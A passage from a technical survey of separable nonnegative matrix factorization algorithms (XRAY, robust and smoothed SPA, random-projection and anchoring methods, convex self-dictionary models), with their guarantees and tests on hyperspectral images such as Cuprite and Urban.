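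Deleting these pixels could remove the pure ones, because noise may push a pure pixel inside the cone. Mizutani proved that if the noise level ε is below ρ/9, the remaining pixels still include a different one for each basis vector, within (9/ρ + 1)ε of it. Here ρ is the smallest value of ‖Wh‖₁ over all vectors h with ‖h‖₁ = 1, which is positive only if the basis vectors are linearly independent.

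The theorem does not guarantee that the linear program will select these pixels, and its results on the reduced data alone were not always accurate. Mizutani therefore adds back some randomly chosen pixels, solves the program several times with different additions, and averages the results. On the urban image, this took 16 minutes and was about as accurate as the 8-hour computation.

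## Finding extreme rays in very large matrices

The linear programs compare every column with all the others, which becomes too expensive when n is large. XRAY, an algorithm that Kumar and colleagues developed from earlier work on convex hulls in computational geometry, compares the columns only with the few it has already selected. It starts with no selected columns, so each column is its own residual, and then builds the data cone one extreme ray at a time:

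1. Pick a column outside the current cone, meaning one whose residual d is not zero.
2. Give every data column x the score dᵀx / s(x), where s(x) is the sum of the entries of x. Select the column with the highest score.
3. Use nonnegative least squares to fit every data column with the closest nonnegative combination of the selected columns. The new residuals are the differences between the columns and their fits.
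4. Repeat until there are r selected columns. The last fit also gives H.

The earlier SPA example had the basis vectors (3, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 2). The table shows XRAY's scores when the data also contain the mixtures (4, 2, 0) and (5/3, 1, 2/3) and step 1 always picks the column with the longest residual. The selected column is in bold.

| Column of X | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
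| (3, 0, 0) | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 2.67 | 0.67 | **1.07** |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.50 | **1.25** | 0 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| (5/3, 1, 2/3) | 2.60 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

SPA would select the mixture (4, 2, 0) first because it is the longest column. XRAY also picks it in step 1, but uses it only as a search direction, and the pure column (3, 0, 0) scores highest in that direction.

### Why the selected column is pure

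Suppose the data are exactly separable, and let z be the fit of the outside column x, so that x = z + d. Since z is the closest point to x in the cone, adding a little of any selected column w to z cannot improve the fit, so dᵀw ≤ 0. Making z slightly longer or shorter cannot improve the fit either, so dᵀz = 0, and therefore dᵀx = dᵀd > 0. The outside column has a positive score and the selected columns do not, so the column with the highest score has not yet been selected.

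This column must also be pure. Step 2 divides by the column sums, so a mixture's score is a weighted average of the pure columns' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them.

The proof requires a unique highest score. If two columns on different rays tie for it, both are extreme, and XRAY adds both. If more than two tie, some may be mixtures, and running XRAY on only the tied columns separates the extreme ones from the mixtures.

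### Selection rules and stopping

Any outside column works when the data are exact, but with noise the choice matters. Kumar and colleagues tested four rules:

- "rand" picks an outside column at random.
- "max" picks the column with the longest residual.
- "dist" picks the column whose residual has the largest positive inner products with the data, measured by their combined Euclidean norm.
- "greedy" skips step 1 and selects the column that would most reduce the total squared residual if added to the fit with nonnegative weights.

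The test matrices had 20 pure columns and 190 random mixtures in 200 dimensions, with Gaussian noise. The max rule recovered the most pure columns, followed by dist and SPA. The random rule found every pure column without noise, but its results worsened quickly when noise was added. The greedy rule missed some pure columns even without noise, but was competitive with SPA on noisy data.

The evidence for XRAY's robustness comes from these experiments. Kumar and colleagues proved that the first three rules are exact on separable data but left a formal noise analysis to future work, so their paper gives no noise limit or error bound to compare with those for SPA and the linear programs.

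As with SPA, the early selections do not depend on r, so a user who does not know r can stop once a new column improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold, or choose the r that performs best on held-out data. Stopping when the residuals reach zero works only for exact data.

### Differences from SPA

XRAY needs no limit on the sums of the weights. It divides by column sums when it computes scores, but it fits the original columns. To measure how much normalization hurts in text analysis, Kumar and colleagues used words as columns, selected 100 words, and trained a classifier on 5% of the documents using only those words. With the greedy rule, accuracy on three collections was 92%, 88% and 83%. When they first divided each column by its sum, accuracy fell to 32%, 75% and 56%.

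In the main comparison, SPA and Hottopixx were run on normalized columns, which partly explains XRAY's better results. For news topics about Iraq and the space shuttle, XRAY chose the words "iraq" and "shuttle", while SPA chose "approves" and "tall". Separability may also be a poor fit for such data. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Based on Divide-and-Conquer*, which presents a method for clustering and topic modeling, reports that separability constraints were too restrictive for noisy real-world problems.

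Like SNPA, XRAY does not allow negative weights in its fits, so it can select more than rank(W) columns, including all four images of Pan and Doshi-Velez. But it can only find extreme rays, so it can miss corners of a convex hull. Of the basis vectors (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), it finds the first two and misses the third, which is the second plus half the first.

The greedy rule solves n nonnegative least-squares problems per round, while SPA needs one matrix-vector product. Kumar and colleagues compute XᵀX once and reuse it, which works well if most of its entries are zero. The table gives running times on eight cores for the greedy rule and for five passes of Hottopixx's approximate solver.

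| Data | Rows × columns | Nonzeros in XᵀX | XRAY, r = 25 | XRAY, r = 100 | XRAY memory | Hottopixx, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 124,708 × 25,998 | 1.8 million | 0.4 s | 9.8 s | 1 GB | 328 s |
| News | 781,265 × 43,001 | 172 million | 15 s | 409 s | 3.6 GB | 1,884 s |
| People and places on web pages | 351,849 × 44,739 | 2.0 billion | 196 s | 1,147 s | 30.2 GB | 1,893 s |

XRAY's speed advantage over Hottopixx shrinks as r grows, because XRAY's later rounds take longer, while Hottopixx's running time hardly depends on r. The advantage also depends on the machine and settings. On the 12-core machine that Bittorf and colleagues used, Hottopixx was about as fast on the same news collection as XRAY is here.

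### Absolute errors and other losses

Least squares gives large errors a lot of influence, so a few badly corrupted entries can distort every fit. *Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization with ℓ1- and Bregman Loss Functions* (Kumar and Sindhwani, 2013) therefore minimizes the sum of absolute errors in a version called RobustXRAY. The score uses a vector of the signs of d instead of d itself, with suitable values between −1 and 1 wherever the residual is zero. As the proof requires, this vector's inner product is at most zero with every selected column and positive with the outside column.

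They also allow any Bregman divergence, which measures the error of approximating a number x by y as

φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

for a strictly convex function φ. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. The score now uses the residual with each entry multiplied by φ″ at the fitted value. The choice of φ can match the noise. For exponentially distributed data, whose standard deviation equals the mean, the matching function is φ(x) = −log x. It gives φ″(y) = 1/y², so errors in large entries count for less.

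Both versions are exact on separable data if the highest score is unique, but analysis of how they handle noise was left to future work. In tests with 20 pure columns among 210, RobustXRAY recovered far more pure columns than SPA, Hottopixx or the original XRAY when about half the entries had positive noise. The exponential version had a similar advantage on exponentially distributed data. On Poisson data, almost all the methods did equally well.

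Kumar and Sindhwani used RobustXRAY to separate moving people from the background in videos from a fixed camera. Each row of X is a frame, so each column records the brightness of one pixel over time. They model the background of every pixel as a nonnegative combination of a few selected pixels, and treat people passing by as sparse errors. If r = 1 and the background stays constant, the best fit is the median of each pixel over time, a common way to estimate a background. A larger r can also represent changes such as lights turning on.

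The standard method for this task, Robust PCA, splits X into a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. RobustXRAY was about as accurate as Robust PCA on videos of a restaurant and an office lobby, more accurate on one of an airport hall, and at least 10 times faster. Kumar and Sindhwani report the best result over a grid of settings for each method, so the comparison does not show how well a user could choose r without knowing the true foreground. They also refined the factors once or twice after selection, so the final basis no longer consists of actual pixels.

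### Tall matrices in one pass

For a matrix too large for memory, reading the data can take longer than the arithmetic. SPA reads the whole matrix once for every column it selects. *Scalable methods for nonnegative matrix factorizations of near-separable tall-and-skinny matrices* (Benson, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reduces the reading to a single pass when X has far more rows than columns.

One approach uses the QR factorization X = QT, in which Q has orthonormal columns and T is an n-by-n triangular matrix. The columns of T have the same lengths and inner products as those of X, because multiplying by Q only rotates them into a higher-dimensional space. If X = WH is separable, then T is also separable, with the corresponding columns as its basis and the same weights H. SPA and greedy XRAY therefore select the same columns from T as from X. Nonnegative least squares on T also gives the same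 H and the same error, so a user can try many values of r without reading X again.

A rotation does not preserve column sums, so methods that normalize the columns need these sums from the original data. The program collects them during the same pass and then divides the columns of T by them. Forming T takes on the order of mn² operations, and the algorithm needs enough memory for an n-by-n matrix. Benson and colleagues put the practical limit at about 30,000 columns on machines with more than 8 GB.

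They tested the method on a cluster with 40 cores, and counted passes over the data instead of reporting running times. Their synthetic matrix had 200 million rows, 200 columns and 20 basis vectors, and took up 286 GB. SPA found all 20 pure columns. Greedy XRAY needed 21 selections to include them all, which is expected because its selection rule is not exact. Adding noise of up to 0.001 per entry did not change the results.

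A larger matrix, with about 4.9 billion rows and 64 columns, contained more than 2 TB of simulated temperatures in a steel block with a foam bubble inside. Each column represented a different bubble radius. With r = 10, each unselected column was approximately a combination of the nearest selected columns on either side, with weights that shifted gradually as the radius changed. The selected columns serve as interpolation points here, and there is no reason to regard them as separate physical ingredients.

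The third data set began as measurements of five fluorescent markers on 40,000 blood cells. To study pairs, Benson and colleagues formed the Kronecker product of this table with itself, which has a row for every pair of cells and a column for every pair of markers. The resulting matrix had 1.6 billion rows and 25 columns and took up 345 GB. XRAY had the smallest error at every r, while SPA's error stayed large until it had selected 22 columns. At r = 16, few of the selected columns involved the second marker, which suggested that it might be redundant. Exactly 16 of the 25 columns do not involve that marker, which fits this interpretation, but they wanted more blood samples to confirm it. They could have computed the same 25-by-25 matrix T from the original table without forming the large matrix, because the QR factor of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the small factors.

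### Random directions and voting

QR reduction requires a small n. Random projections can also handle many columns in one pass, because a linear function on a point cloud reaches its maximum and minimum at corners. In *A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization*, Damle and Sun (2015) draw many random vectors g with independent Gaussian entries. For each g, they compute gᵀx for every column x and record the columns with the largest and smallest values. For nonnegative factorization, the columns must first be scaled consistently, for example so that each sums to one.

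How often a corner wins depends on its shape. Let ω_k be the fraction of all directions in which basis vector k is the maximum. These fractions add up to 1. Each random vector finds the corner as a maximum or minimum with probability 2ω_k, so t vectors all miss it with probability (1 − 2ω_k)ᵗ. Adding up these probabilities shows that the method finds all r corners with probability at least 1 − δ if

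t > log(r/δ) / log(1/(1 − 2ω_min)),

where ω_min is the smallest fraction. With 20 equally exposed corners and δ = 0.01, 73 random vectors are enough. If one corner has a fraction of only 0.001, the bound rises to about 3,800.

If all the fractions are equal, t grows like r log r and does not depend on the number of data points. But a corner that barely sticks out of the hull can have a tiny fraction. Damle and Sun derive a lower bound on ω_min from the distance of each corner to the hull of the others, and this bound shrinks exponentially with r. In their tests with 500 points in 1,000 dimensions, a small multiple of r log r vectors was enough for well-conditioned random bases. For a basis of nearly dependent vectors, a success rate of about 95% required slightly more than 10r log r.

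With noise, mixtures can also become corners. Damle and Sun keep the columns selected most often, assuming that false corners stick out only slightly. They tested this with 20 basis vectors, the 190 midpoints between them and about 1,200 random vectors. Every column was selected at least once, but at low noise the counts dropped sharply after the top 20. At higher noise the drop disappeared. Counting selections cannot distinguish a false corner from a true one that is equally flat. As an alternative, they fit the data with all the selected columns and penalize each additional column used. In their tests, this gave similar errors with few or many random vectors.

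Random projection is easy to distribute because each machine can apply the same random vectors to its own data points and return only the most extreme point for each vector, along with its value. Finding the corners takes one pass over the data, and computing H takes another. Benson and colleagues combined random projection with the QR reduction in a single pass, and the combined method also found all 20 pure columns in their synthetic matrix.

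### Divide-and-conquer anchoring

Projecting onto a plane instead of a line allows an algorithm to work with cones directly, because a column's angle does not depend on its length. *Divide-and-conquer anchoring for near-separable nonnegative matrix factorization and completion in high dimensions* (2013) introduced this approach for separable data, and *Divide-and-Conquer Learning by Anchoring a Conical Hull* (Zhou, Bilmes and Guestrin, 2014) extended it to other models. For each of s random planes, the algorithm projects all the columns and records the two at the edges of the projected cone. It then returns the r columns recorded most often.

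The edges are the columns with the smallest and largest angles to an axis, so finding them requires no optimization. The projected cone must not cover the whole plane, because it would then have no edges. Projecting nonnegative data onto two randomly chosen coordinates, which Zhou and colleagues also allow, avoids this problem.

On the order of r log r planes are provably enough if every pure column is sufficiently exposed. A pure column that barely sticks out from the cone of the others is the most likely to be missed, but losing it changes the cone very little. The reconstruction error can therefore be small even when the algorithm returns the wrong columns.

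On random 300-by-500 matrices, Zhou and colleagues used between 50 and 175 planes. At noise levels above 0.2, SPA and XRAY recovered the pure columns slightly more accurately, but divide-and-conquer anchoring was much faster than either. Its speed advantage over SPA cannot come from doing less arithmetic if the projections are dense. Each plane yields at most two columns, so finding r columns requires at least r/2 planes, and projecting onto that many takes about 2mnr operations, as many as SPA uses in total. The method can save time by using sparse projections or by processing the planes in parallel, whereas SPA must run its rounds in sequence.

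Later work sought algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than the size of the matrix. In *Quantum Divide-and-Conquer Anchoring for Separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) give an algorithm that performs the projections on a quantum computer. Its running time is polynomial in log(m + n) if r is of order log(m + n), the matrix entries can be accessed quantumly, and an assumption holds about how easily measurements reveal the largest projected value. They report no experiments. *A Quantum-inspired Algorithm for General Minimum Conical Hull Problems* (2019) builds on the same divide-and-conquer scheme to handle problems where the basis vectors come from a second data set.

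## Outliers and groups of nearly pure columns

The guarantees so far assume that every column has little noise. A single badly corrupted column, such as a pixel spoiled by sensor interference, violates this assumption and can make any method that looks for extreme points fail, because an outlier that no mixture of the other columns reproduces is an extreme point. SPA selects it if it is long, the hull test keeps it, and Hottopixx must give it a diagonal weight near 1. With r basis vectors and t such outliers, the hull has r + t corners. A method that returns only r of them misses a basis vector for every outlier it selects.

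Suppose the data contain the pure columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), 100 copies of the mixture (½, ½, 0), and the outlier (0, 0, 3). With r = 2, SPA selects the outlier first and then one pure column, so it misses the other. Unlike the pure columns, the outlier helps to reconstruct only itself, and both of the following repairs use this difference.

### Selecting extra columns

Gillis and Vavasis use SPA to select r + t columns, fit each data column as a combination of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to at most one, and keep the r selected columns with the largest total weight. In the example, SPA selects three columns. Each pure column has a total weight of 51, one from itself and 50 from the mixtures, while the outlier's total is 1.

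The method works on exact data if the basis vectors and outliers are linearly independent and every basis vector appears in at least one mixture. Independence limits the number of outliers to m − r. The method cannot distinguish a material that appears in only one pixel from an outlier, because both have a total weight of 1.

With noise, each basis vector must appear in larger amounts. Let B be the matrix of basis vectors and outliers together. The noise must satisfy the theorem for plain SPA with B in place of W and r + t in place of r, so that every selected column has an error of at most ε̄. Each fitted weight can then be wrong by up to 2(ε̄ + ε)/σ_{r+t}(B), and these errors can add up over all n columns. Gillis and Vavasis therefore require the total weight of each basis vector in the mixtures to exceed

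2(2n − r − t)(ε̄ + ε)/σ_{r+t}(B).

For large n, this means an average weight of about 4(ε̄ + ε)/σ_{r+t}(B). If the columns of B are orthonormal and ε = 0.0001, the guarantee covers only materials that make up at least 3.3% of the image on average.

Gillis and Luce suggest the same test for their linear program. An outlier has a large diagonal entry in C because no other columns can reproduce it, but the rest of its row is close to zero. Their program can give outliers these extra large entries because, unlike Hottopixx, it does not fix the sum of the diagonal at r. The neighbor test of Jin and colleagues also removes isolated outliers, but it can delete a pure column that has no close neighbors.

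### Checking the error at each selection

The other fix avoids selecting outliers in the first place. The algorithm in *Successive Projection Algorithm Robust to Outliers* (Gillis, 2019) considers d candidates in each round and selects the one whose projection leaves the smallest sum of residual column lengths.

In the example, projecting out the outlier reduces this sum by 3, the outlier's length. Projecting out (1, 0, 0) removes a column of length 1 and shortens each of the 100 mixtures from 0.71 to 0.5, which reduces the sum by 21.7. The algorithm therefore selects the pure column, and would select the outlier only if it were longer than 21.7. If the algorithm compared sums of squared lengths, it would select an outlier longer than 5.1.

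The candidates must include a column that is not an outlier. The longest column is the first candidate. To find the next, the algorithm shrinks the data along the first candidate's direction until another column's squared length is, say, four times that candidate's, and then takes the longest column again. In the example, this shrinks the outlier to a length of ½, so a pure column becomes the second candidate. Gillis rejected random changes to the length measure because a very long outlier would probably remain the longest column.

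Each candidate maximizes a strongly convex function, so the general theorem of Gillis and Vavasis still gives a guarantee for data with low noise and no outliers. Gillis left explicit bounds for data with outliers to future work and recommended choosing d on the order of the number of outliers. In tests with 10 basis vectors, 1,000 data columns and 10 long outliers, d = 20 was too small. With d = 40 or more, the method found over 99% of the pure columns when m was at least 25. It failed at m = 10, where the basis vectors and outliers are linearly dependent.

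On an aerial image of San Diego with r = 8, plain SPA selected five outliers. The robust version selected two with d = 10 and none with d = 20, and the relative reconstruction error fell from 12.62% to 6.63% and 6.03%, respectively. The version with d = 20 took 124 seconds instead of 2.9. On an image without outliers, it gave the same error as SPA.

### Averaging nearly pure columns

Unlike an outlier, a basis vector may have many nearly pure columns, because a field of grass can fill hundreds of pixels. Averaging them reduces the noise that SPA leaves in the single column it returns. If p pure columns w + n₁, …, w + n_p contain the same basis vector w, their average has the error (n₁ + … + n_p)/p. Suppose the noise columns are independent with mean zero and an expected squared length of τ². The products of different noise columns then average to zero, so

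E‖(n₁ + … + n_p)/p‖² = pτ²/p² = τ²/p.

The typical error therefore falls from τ to τ/√p. In the earlier image example, where the noise has standard deviation s per entry, averaging 100 pure pixels reduces the length of a typical noise column from 13.7s to about 1.4s.

This calculation assumes that the choice of columns does not depend on their noise. Averaging does not fully remove the bias of extreme-point methods toward columns that noise has pushed outward.

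### Learning a latent simplex

Bhattacharyya and Kannan (2019), in *Finding a latent k-simplex in O∗(k · nnz(data)) time via Subset Smoothing*, deal with this by bounding the error of every possible group at once. They were interested in data such as short documents, where the noise in a single column can be as large as the distance between two topics. Instead of limiting the noise in each column, they limit the spectral norm ‖N‖₂. For a group S of p columns, let 1_S be the vector with ones at the positions in S and zeros elsewhere. Its length is √p, so the average noise in the group satisfies

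‖N1_S/p‖ ≤ ‖N‖₂√p/p = ‖N‖₂/√p.

This holds even if an adversary chooses the group after seeing the noise. In the image example, ‖N‖₂ is about 232s, so the bound is less than the length of the longest noise column (17s) only for groups of more than about 190 pixels. For 2,400 pixels, or 5% of the image, the bound is 4.7s.

If every basis vector has at least p columns whose noiseless versions lie within 4‖N‖₂/√p of it, the averages of all groups of p columns form a polytope close to the convex hull of W. There are far too many groups to list, but a linear function is easy to maximize over their averages, because the best group consists of the p columns with the largest values. The algorithm works as follows:

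1. Pick a random direction u in the space spanned by the r leading left singular vectors of X, orthogonal to the averages found so far.
2. Compute uᵀx for every column x. Take the p columns with the largest values or the p with the smallest, whichever group's average value is further from zero.
3. Average these columns to estimate one basis vector, and repeat until there are r estimates.

With p = 1, this is essentially vertex component analysis. The running time is proportional to r times the number of nonzero entries in X, plus r²m, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the data's geometry.

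Let a be the shortest distance from any basis vector to the span of the others, divided by K(W). If

‖N‖₂/√p ≤ a³ · min‖w_k‖ / (4500r⁹),

then with probability at least 1 − c/√r, for some constant c, every error is at most (150r⁴/a)‖N‖₂/√p. For five orthonormal basis vectors, the left side of the condition must be below about 10⁻¹⁰, so the constants are useless in practice. But neither bound contains a factor that grows with m or n. Bhattacharyya and Kannan also show that an error of smaller order than ‖N‖₂/√p, even for r = 2, would reveal hidden cliques in random graphs that no known efficient algorithm could find.

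### Smoothed SPA and vertex component analysis

Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo (2021), in *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, adapted this idea to two standard algorithms. Smoothed vertex component analysis keeps the random directions. Smoothed SPA uses the longest residual column as the direction, takes the p columns that extend furthest along it, combines them by their mean or entry-by-entry median, and projects out the result. It reduces to SPA when p = 1 but has no noise guarantee for larger p.

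Choosing p too large introduces an error that averaging cannot remove. If only p′ of the p selected columns are pure and the others have the average c, the mean differs from w by (1 − p′/p)‖w − c‖ even without noise. With p′ = 10 and p = 15, the estimate moves a third of the way toward c. The median is less sensitive to the impure columns. As long as p < 2p′, most of the selected columns are pure, so each entry of the median lies within the range of the pure columns' values. In simulations with Gaussian noise, the mean was slightly better for small p, and the median was better when p was too large. When the noise was very high, even too large a p was better than p = 1, because the reduction in noise outweighed the added impurity.

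The table gives the relative reconstruction error of smoothed SPA with the median, in percent, on three aerial images.

| p | San Diego | Urban | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain SPA) | 5.90 | 9.46 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 9.29 | 6.65 | 4.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.82 | 6.22 | 8.05 |
| 2,000 | 4.32 | 6.11 | 7.86 |
| 5,000 | 4.65 | 5.91 | 5.38 |

Nadisic and colleagues attribute the jumps for San Diego and Terrain to small groups of very long columns, which can still determine the direction. Smoothed vertex component analysis was more stable. For every p and every image, its median error over 30 runs was lower than without smoothing.

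They had also set the most extreme pixels to zero before running any algorithm. For San Diego this affected only 19 of 160,000 pixels, yet plain SPA then had an error of 5.90%, about the same as Gillis's robust version on the full image. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the zeroed pixels no longer count toward the error, but this simple cleaning may achieve much of what robust SPA does.

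In experiments, smoothed vertex component analysis also beat the algorithm of Bhattacharyya and Kannan, mainly because of a change to step 2. The tested version of their algorithm takes the p largest absolute values, which can mix columns from opposite corners. The original already avoids this by taking all p columns from the same end.

With random directions, one can run an algorithm many times and keep the result with the smallest reconstruction error. Randomized SPA, a method in the thesis *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), applies this to SPA by measuring column lengths after a random linear transformation. Depending on its settings, the method ranges from plain SPA to vertex component analysis. SPA's noise guarantee carries over, with bounds that depend on the settings. The best of many runs usually performs better than SPA.

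### A convex model that finds the groups

Smoothed SPA needs a value for p, which users rarely know and which may differ between basis vectors. In November 2025, Pan and colleagues published a self-dictionary model that can determine the group sizes itself. It has the same constraints as Gillis and Luce's linear program with tolerance 2ε, but minimizes the sum of squares

C₁₁² + C₂₂² + … + C_nn²

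instead of a weighted sum of the diagonal entries. Squaring favors dividing a vote equally among copies. One full vote costs 1, while two half votes cost only ½. If three basis vectors have two, three and one exact copies, the optimal votes are ½ for each copy of the first, ⅓ for each copy of the second and 1 for the third. Split votes can make Hottopixx miss a basis vector, but here they show the size of each group.

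Suppose every basis vector has p pure columns, and let β again be the largest single weight in any other column. Pan and colleagues state that the votes identify all the pure columns if

ε < κ(W)(1 − β)/(18pr).

The proof omits a square and a factor of 1 + κ(W)β, so the constant should be up to four times larger, but this doesn't change the dependence on p. The limit becomes stricter as p grows because the model has to identify more columns, each with a smaller weight. The guaranteed error is still ε, since an adversary could add the same noise to every copy. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, averaging the identified columns reduces the expected error by a factor of √p.

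The model also selects outliers, so a later clustering step must place them in groups where most columns are pure. The outliers then don't affect the median. In a test with five groups of 10 exact copies, the median recovered W perfectly with up to nine outliers, while the error of the mean grew with every outlier added.

The practical algorithm minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the squared votes, so the theorem does not directly cover it. It needs r and the total number of columns to keep, but not the size of each group. The table compares it with SPA and smoothed SPA on three images. Each cell gives the relative reconstruction error, followed by the relative error of the estimated basis vectors, both in percent.

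| Image | Convex model | SPA | Smoothed SPA, tuned p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper Ridge, r = 4 | 4.93 / 6.23 | 8.69 / 48.47 | 6.58 / 26.74 |
| Urban, r = 6 | 6.64 / 12.7 | 10.3 / 66.8 | 8.01 / 43.9 |
| Samson, r = 3 | 4.12 / 2.60 | 6.07 / 11.4 | 4.19 / 2.59 |

The convex model was clearly more accurate than smoothed SPA on the first two images and matched it on the third. The errors in the basis vectors depend on published reference spectra. Nadisic and colleagues caution that numerical methods produced such references for images like Urban, so the references may not match the materials on the ground. The convex model took 10 to 30 minutes per image, even though it used only a ninth of Urban's pixels, while SPA and smoothed SPA took a few seconds.

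## Pure pixels in hyperspectral images

Hyperspectral imaging offers the best test of separability because its basis vectors, unlike topics in text, correspond to physical materials that researchers can examine directly. A laboratory can measure the spectrum of a piece of alunite, and a geologist can visit the spot that a pixel covers. Remote sensing researchers call the basis vectors endmembers and the weights abundances.

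The linear mixing model describes the spectrum of pixel j as x_j = Wh_j + n_j, where the weights in h_j are nonnegative and sum to one. Each weight is the fraction of the pixel's area that one material covers. Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues explain in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) that the model holds when the materials lie side by side in patches, like the squares of a checkerboard, and each ray of light interacts with only one of them. The mixing then happens inside the camera, which records a weighted average of the patches' spectra because its resolution is too coarse to separate them. The term n_j covers sensor noise and departures from these conditions.

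Whether a pixel counts as pure depends on the purpose of the analysis. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues give the example of a brick pavement with mortar between the bricks and two kinds of plants in the cracks. A pixel that contains both brick and mortar is pure if the analyst treats them as one material, but mixed if the analyst needs to measure the mortar.

### The classical extractors

Remote sensing researchers developed several methods for finding pure pixels before anyone proved noise guarantees for those methods. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) still lists three of them as the typical choices: the pixel purity index, N-FINDR and vertex component analysis.

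The pixel purity index works much like Damle and Sun's voting method. It counts how often each pixel has the largest or smallest inner product with random directions, and returns the r pixels with the highest counts. Gillis and Vavasis point out that several nearly pure pixels of the same material split the count among themselves, so an isolated odd pixel can outrank all of them. The method can also return two pixels of one material and none of another.

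N-FINDR looks for the r pixels that form the simplex with the largest volume. As *Comparison of VCA and GAEE algorithms for Endmember Extraction* (2018) describes, it tries out new pixels as corners and accepts one if the volume increases. To see why the largest simplex has pure corners, first reduce exact data to r − 1 dimensions. Let H_S be the r-by-r matrix of weights of the chosen pixels. Because its columns sum to one, the volume of their simplex is

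|det(H_S)| × (volume of the simplex with corners W).

Each column of H_S has Euclidean length at most 1, so the determinant is at most 1 in absolute value. It reaches 1 only if the columns are r different unit vectors, which means the chosen pixels are pure and show different materials.

In each round, vertex component analysis picks a random direction u orthogonal to all the pixels selected so far and selects the pixel x with the largest |uᵀx|. For a mixture, uᵀx is the weighted average of the values for the pure pixels, and the materials already found contribute zero. On exact data, the maximum therefore almost always occurs at a pure pixel of a new material. The automatic target generation process, which is the same algorithm as SPA, instead selects the pixel with the longest residual.

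### Why a norm tolerates more noise than a linear function

Vertex component analysis is weak under noise because its selection rule is linear. If the pure pixels are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and noise moves their even mixture from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.51), the mixture becomes a third corner. It then has the largest |uᵀx| for about 1.3% of all directions u, so vertex component analysis has about a 1.3% chance of selecting it first. Smaller noise lowers this chance but never makes it zero. SPA compares lengths instead, and the mixture has length 0.72, while the pure pixels have length 1. Noise would have to move the mixture outward by 0.29 from (0.5, 0.5) before SPA selected it.

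The pixel purity index is less fragile in this example. With 1,000 random directions, it would count the mixture about 13 times, far less often than either pure pixel. N-FINDR also maximizes a linear function when it replaces a single corner, but the other corners determine the direction. If those corners are already pure, a pixel with half its weight on the missing material gives only half the volume that a pure pixel of that material would.

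Gillis and Vavasis also included the pixel purity index in their tests of SPA on random matrices. In the test where midpoints were pushed outward, the index tolerated 69% as much noise as SPA, while vertex component analysis always failed. In the test with random mixtures and Gaussian noise, vertex component analysis tolerated 88% as much noise as SPA, but the index failed at every positive noise level because each pure column appeared twice and the two copies split the count.

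SPA and vertex component analysis differ much less on real images. Nadisic and colleagues ran vertex component analysis 30 times on each of three aerial images. The table shows both methods' relative reconstruction errors, in percent.

| Image | SPA | Vertex component analysis, median | Vertex component analysis, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.95–6.90 |
| Urban | 9.46 | 9.13 | 6.25–12.23 |
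| Terrain | 5.01 | 5.11 | 4.03–8.70 |

The random directions mainly make the results vary from run to run. Keeping the best of 30 runs gives a smaller error than SPA on all three images.

### Checking minerals at Cuprite

An image of Cuprite, a mineral site in Nevada, provides the most independent check because researchers can compare extracted pixels with the US Geological Survey's published library of mineral spectra, which were measured in the laboratory. AVIRIS, an airborne camera developed by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recorded the area in 224 wavelength bands. The widely used part of the image has 250 by 190 pixels and 188 usable bands.

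The usual measure is the spectral angle, the angle between two spectra treated as vectors. It ignores differences in overall brightness. The angle between the grass and road spectra in the first section is 35 degrees. A pixel with 30% grass and 70% road is 20 degrees from pure grass, and one with 90% grass and 10% road is 2 degrees away.

*Hyperspectral Unmixing via Turbo Bilinear Approximate Message Passing* (2015) compares six methods on Cuprite. Vertex component analysis had median angles of 10.45 degrees for well-crystallized kaolinite, 9.22 for partially crystallized kaolinite and 6.55 for alunite, each within a quarter of a degree of the best method's.

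Even the best methods had errors this large, so much of the angle may come from the reference spectra, because laboratory conditions differ from those in the field. *MiSiSUn* (2026) attributes one of its discrepancies at Cuprite to a possible mismatch between the library and the image. Angles of 6 to 10 degrees can confirm that a pixel looks like alunite, but they would not reveal a 10% impurity like the one in the grass example.

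The library also contains several spectra for the same mineral. *MiSiSUn* favored those that gave maps resembling a geological reference map when used to unmix the image. Because this choice uses the image, the chosen spectra are a less independent reference.

Researchers disagree on how many materials the Cuprite scene contains. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2017) reports counts of 10, 12 and 14, depending on how finely researchers divide minerals with nearly identical spectra. Different minerals can also be hard to tell apart. *Automatic Target Detection for Sparse Hyperspectral Images* (2019) uses 72 pixels from the scene as pure alunite, but warns that alunite and kaolinite have overlapping spectral features.

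### Urban, Jasper Ridge and Samson

Other standard scenes show everyday materials. Jasper Ridge contains trees, water, soil and road, Samson contains the first three, and Urban adds asphalt, grass and two kinds of roof. Mizutani's data-reduction study, first posted in December 2025, compares several methods on these scenes using a mean-removed spectral angle, which is computed after subtracting each spectrum's average and rescaled so that 100 stands for 180 degrees. The table gives the average score over the materials in each scene. The minimum-volume method does not need pure pixels.

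| Method | Jasper Ridge | Samson | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 21.32 | 25.14 | 17.81 |
| SPA with ellipsoid preprocessing | 17.75 | 2.64 | 17.00 |
| SNPA | 22.15 | 2.88 | 19.68 |
| Vertex component analysis | 26.07 | 3.30 | 28.02 |
| Minimum-volume method | 9.59 | 11.92 | 13.01 |
| Linear program on reduced data | 7.10 | 3.05 | 7.98 |

The linear program was clearly the most accurate method on Jasper Ridge and Urban, and close to the best on Samson. Reducing the number of pixels lowered its accuracy only slightly. With all the pixels, it scored 6.82 on Jasper Ridge and 7.90 on Urban. The reduction cut its running time on Jasper Ridge from 272 seconds to 8. SPA and vertex component analysis took only a few seconds even on Urban.

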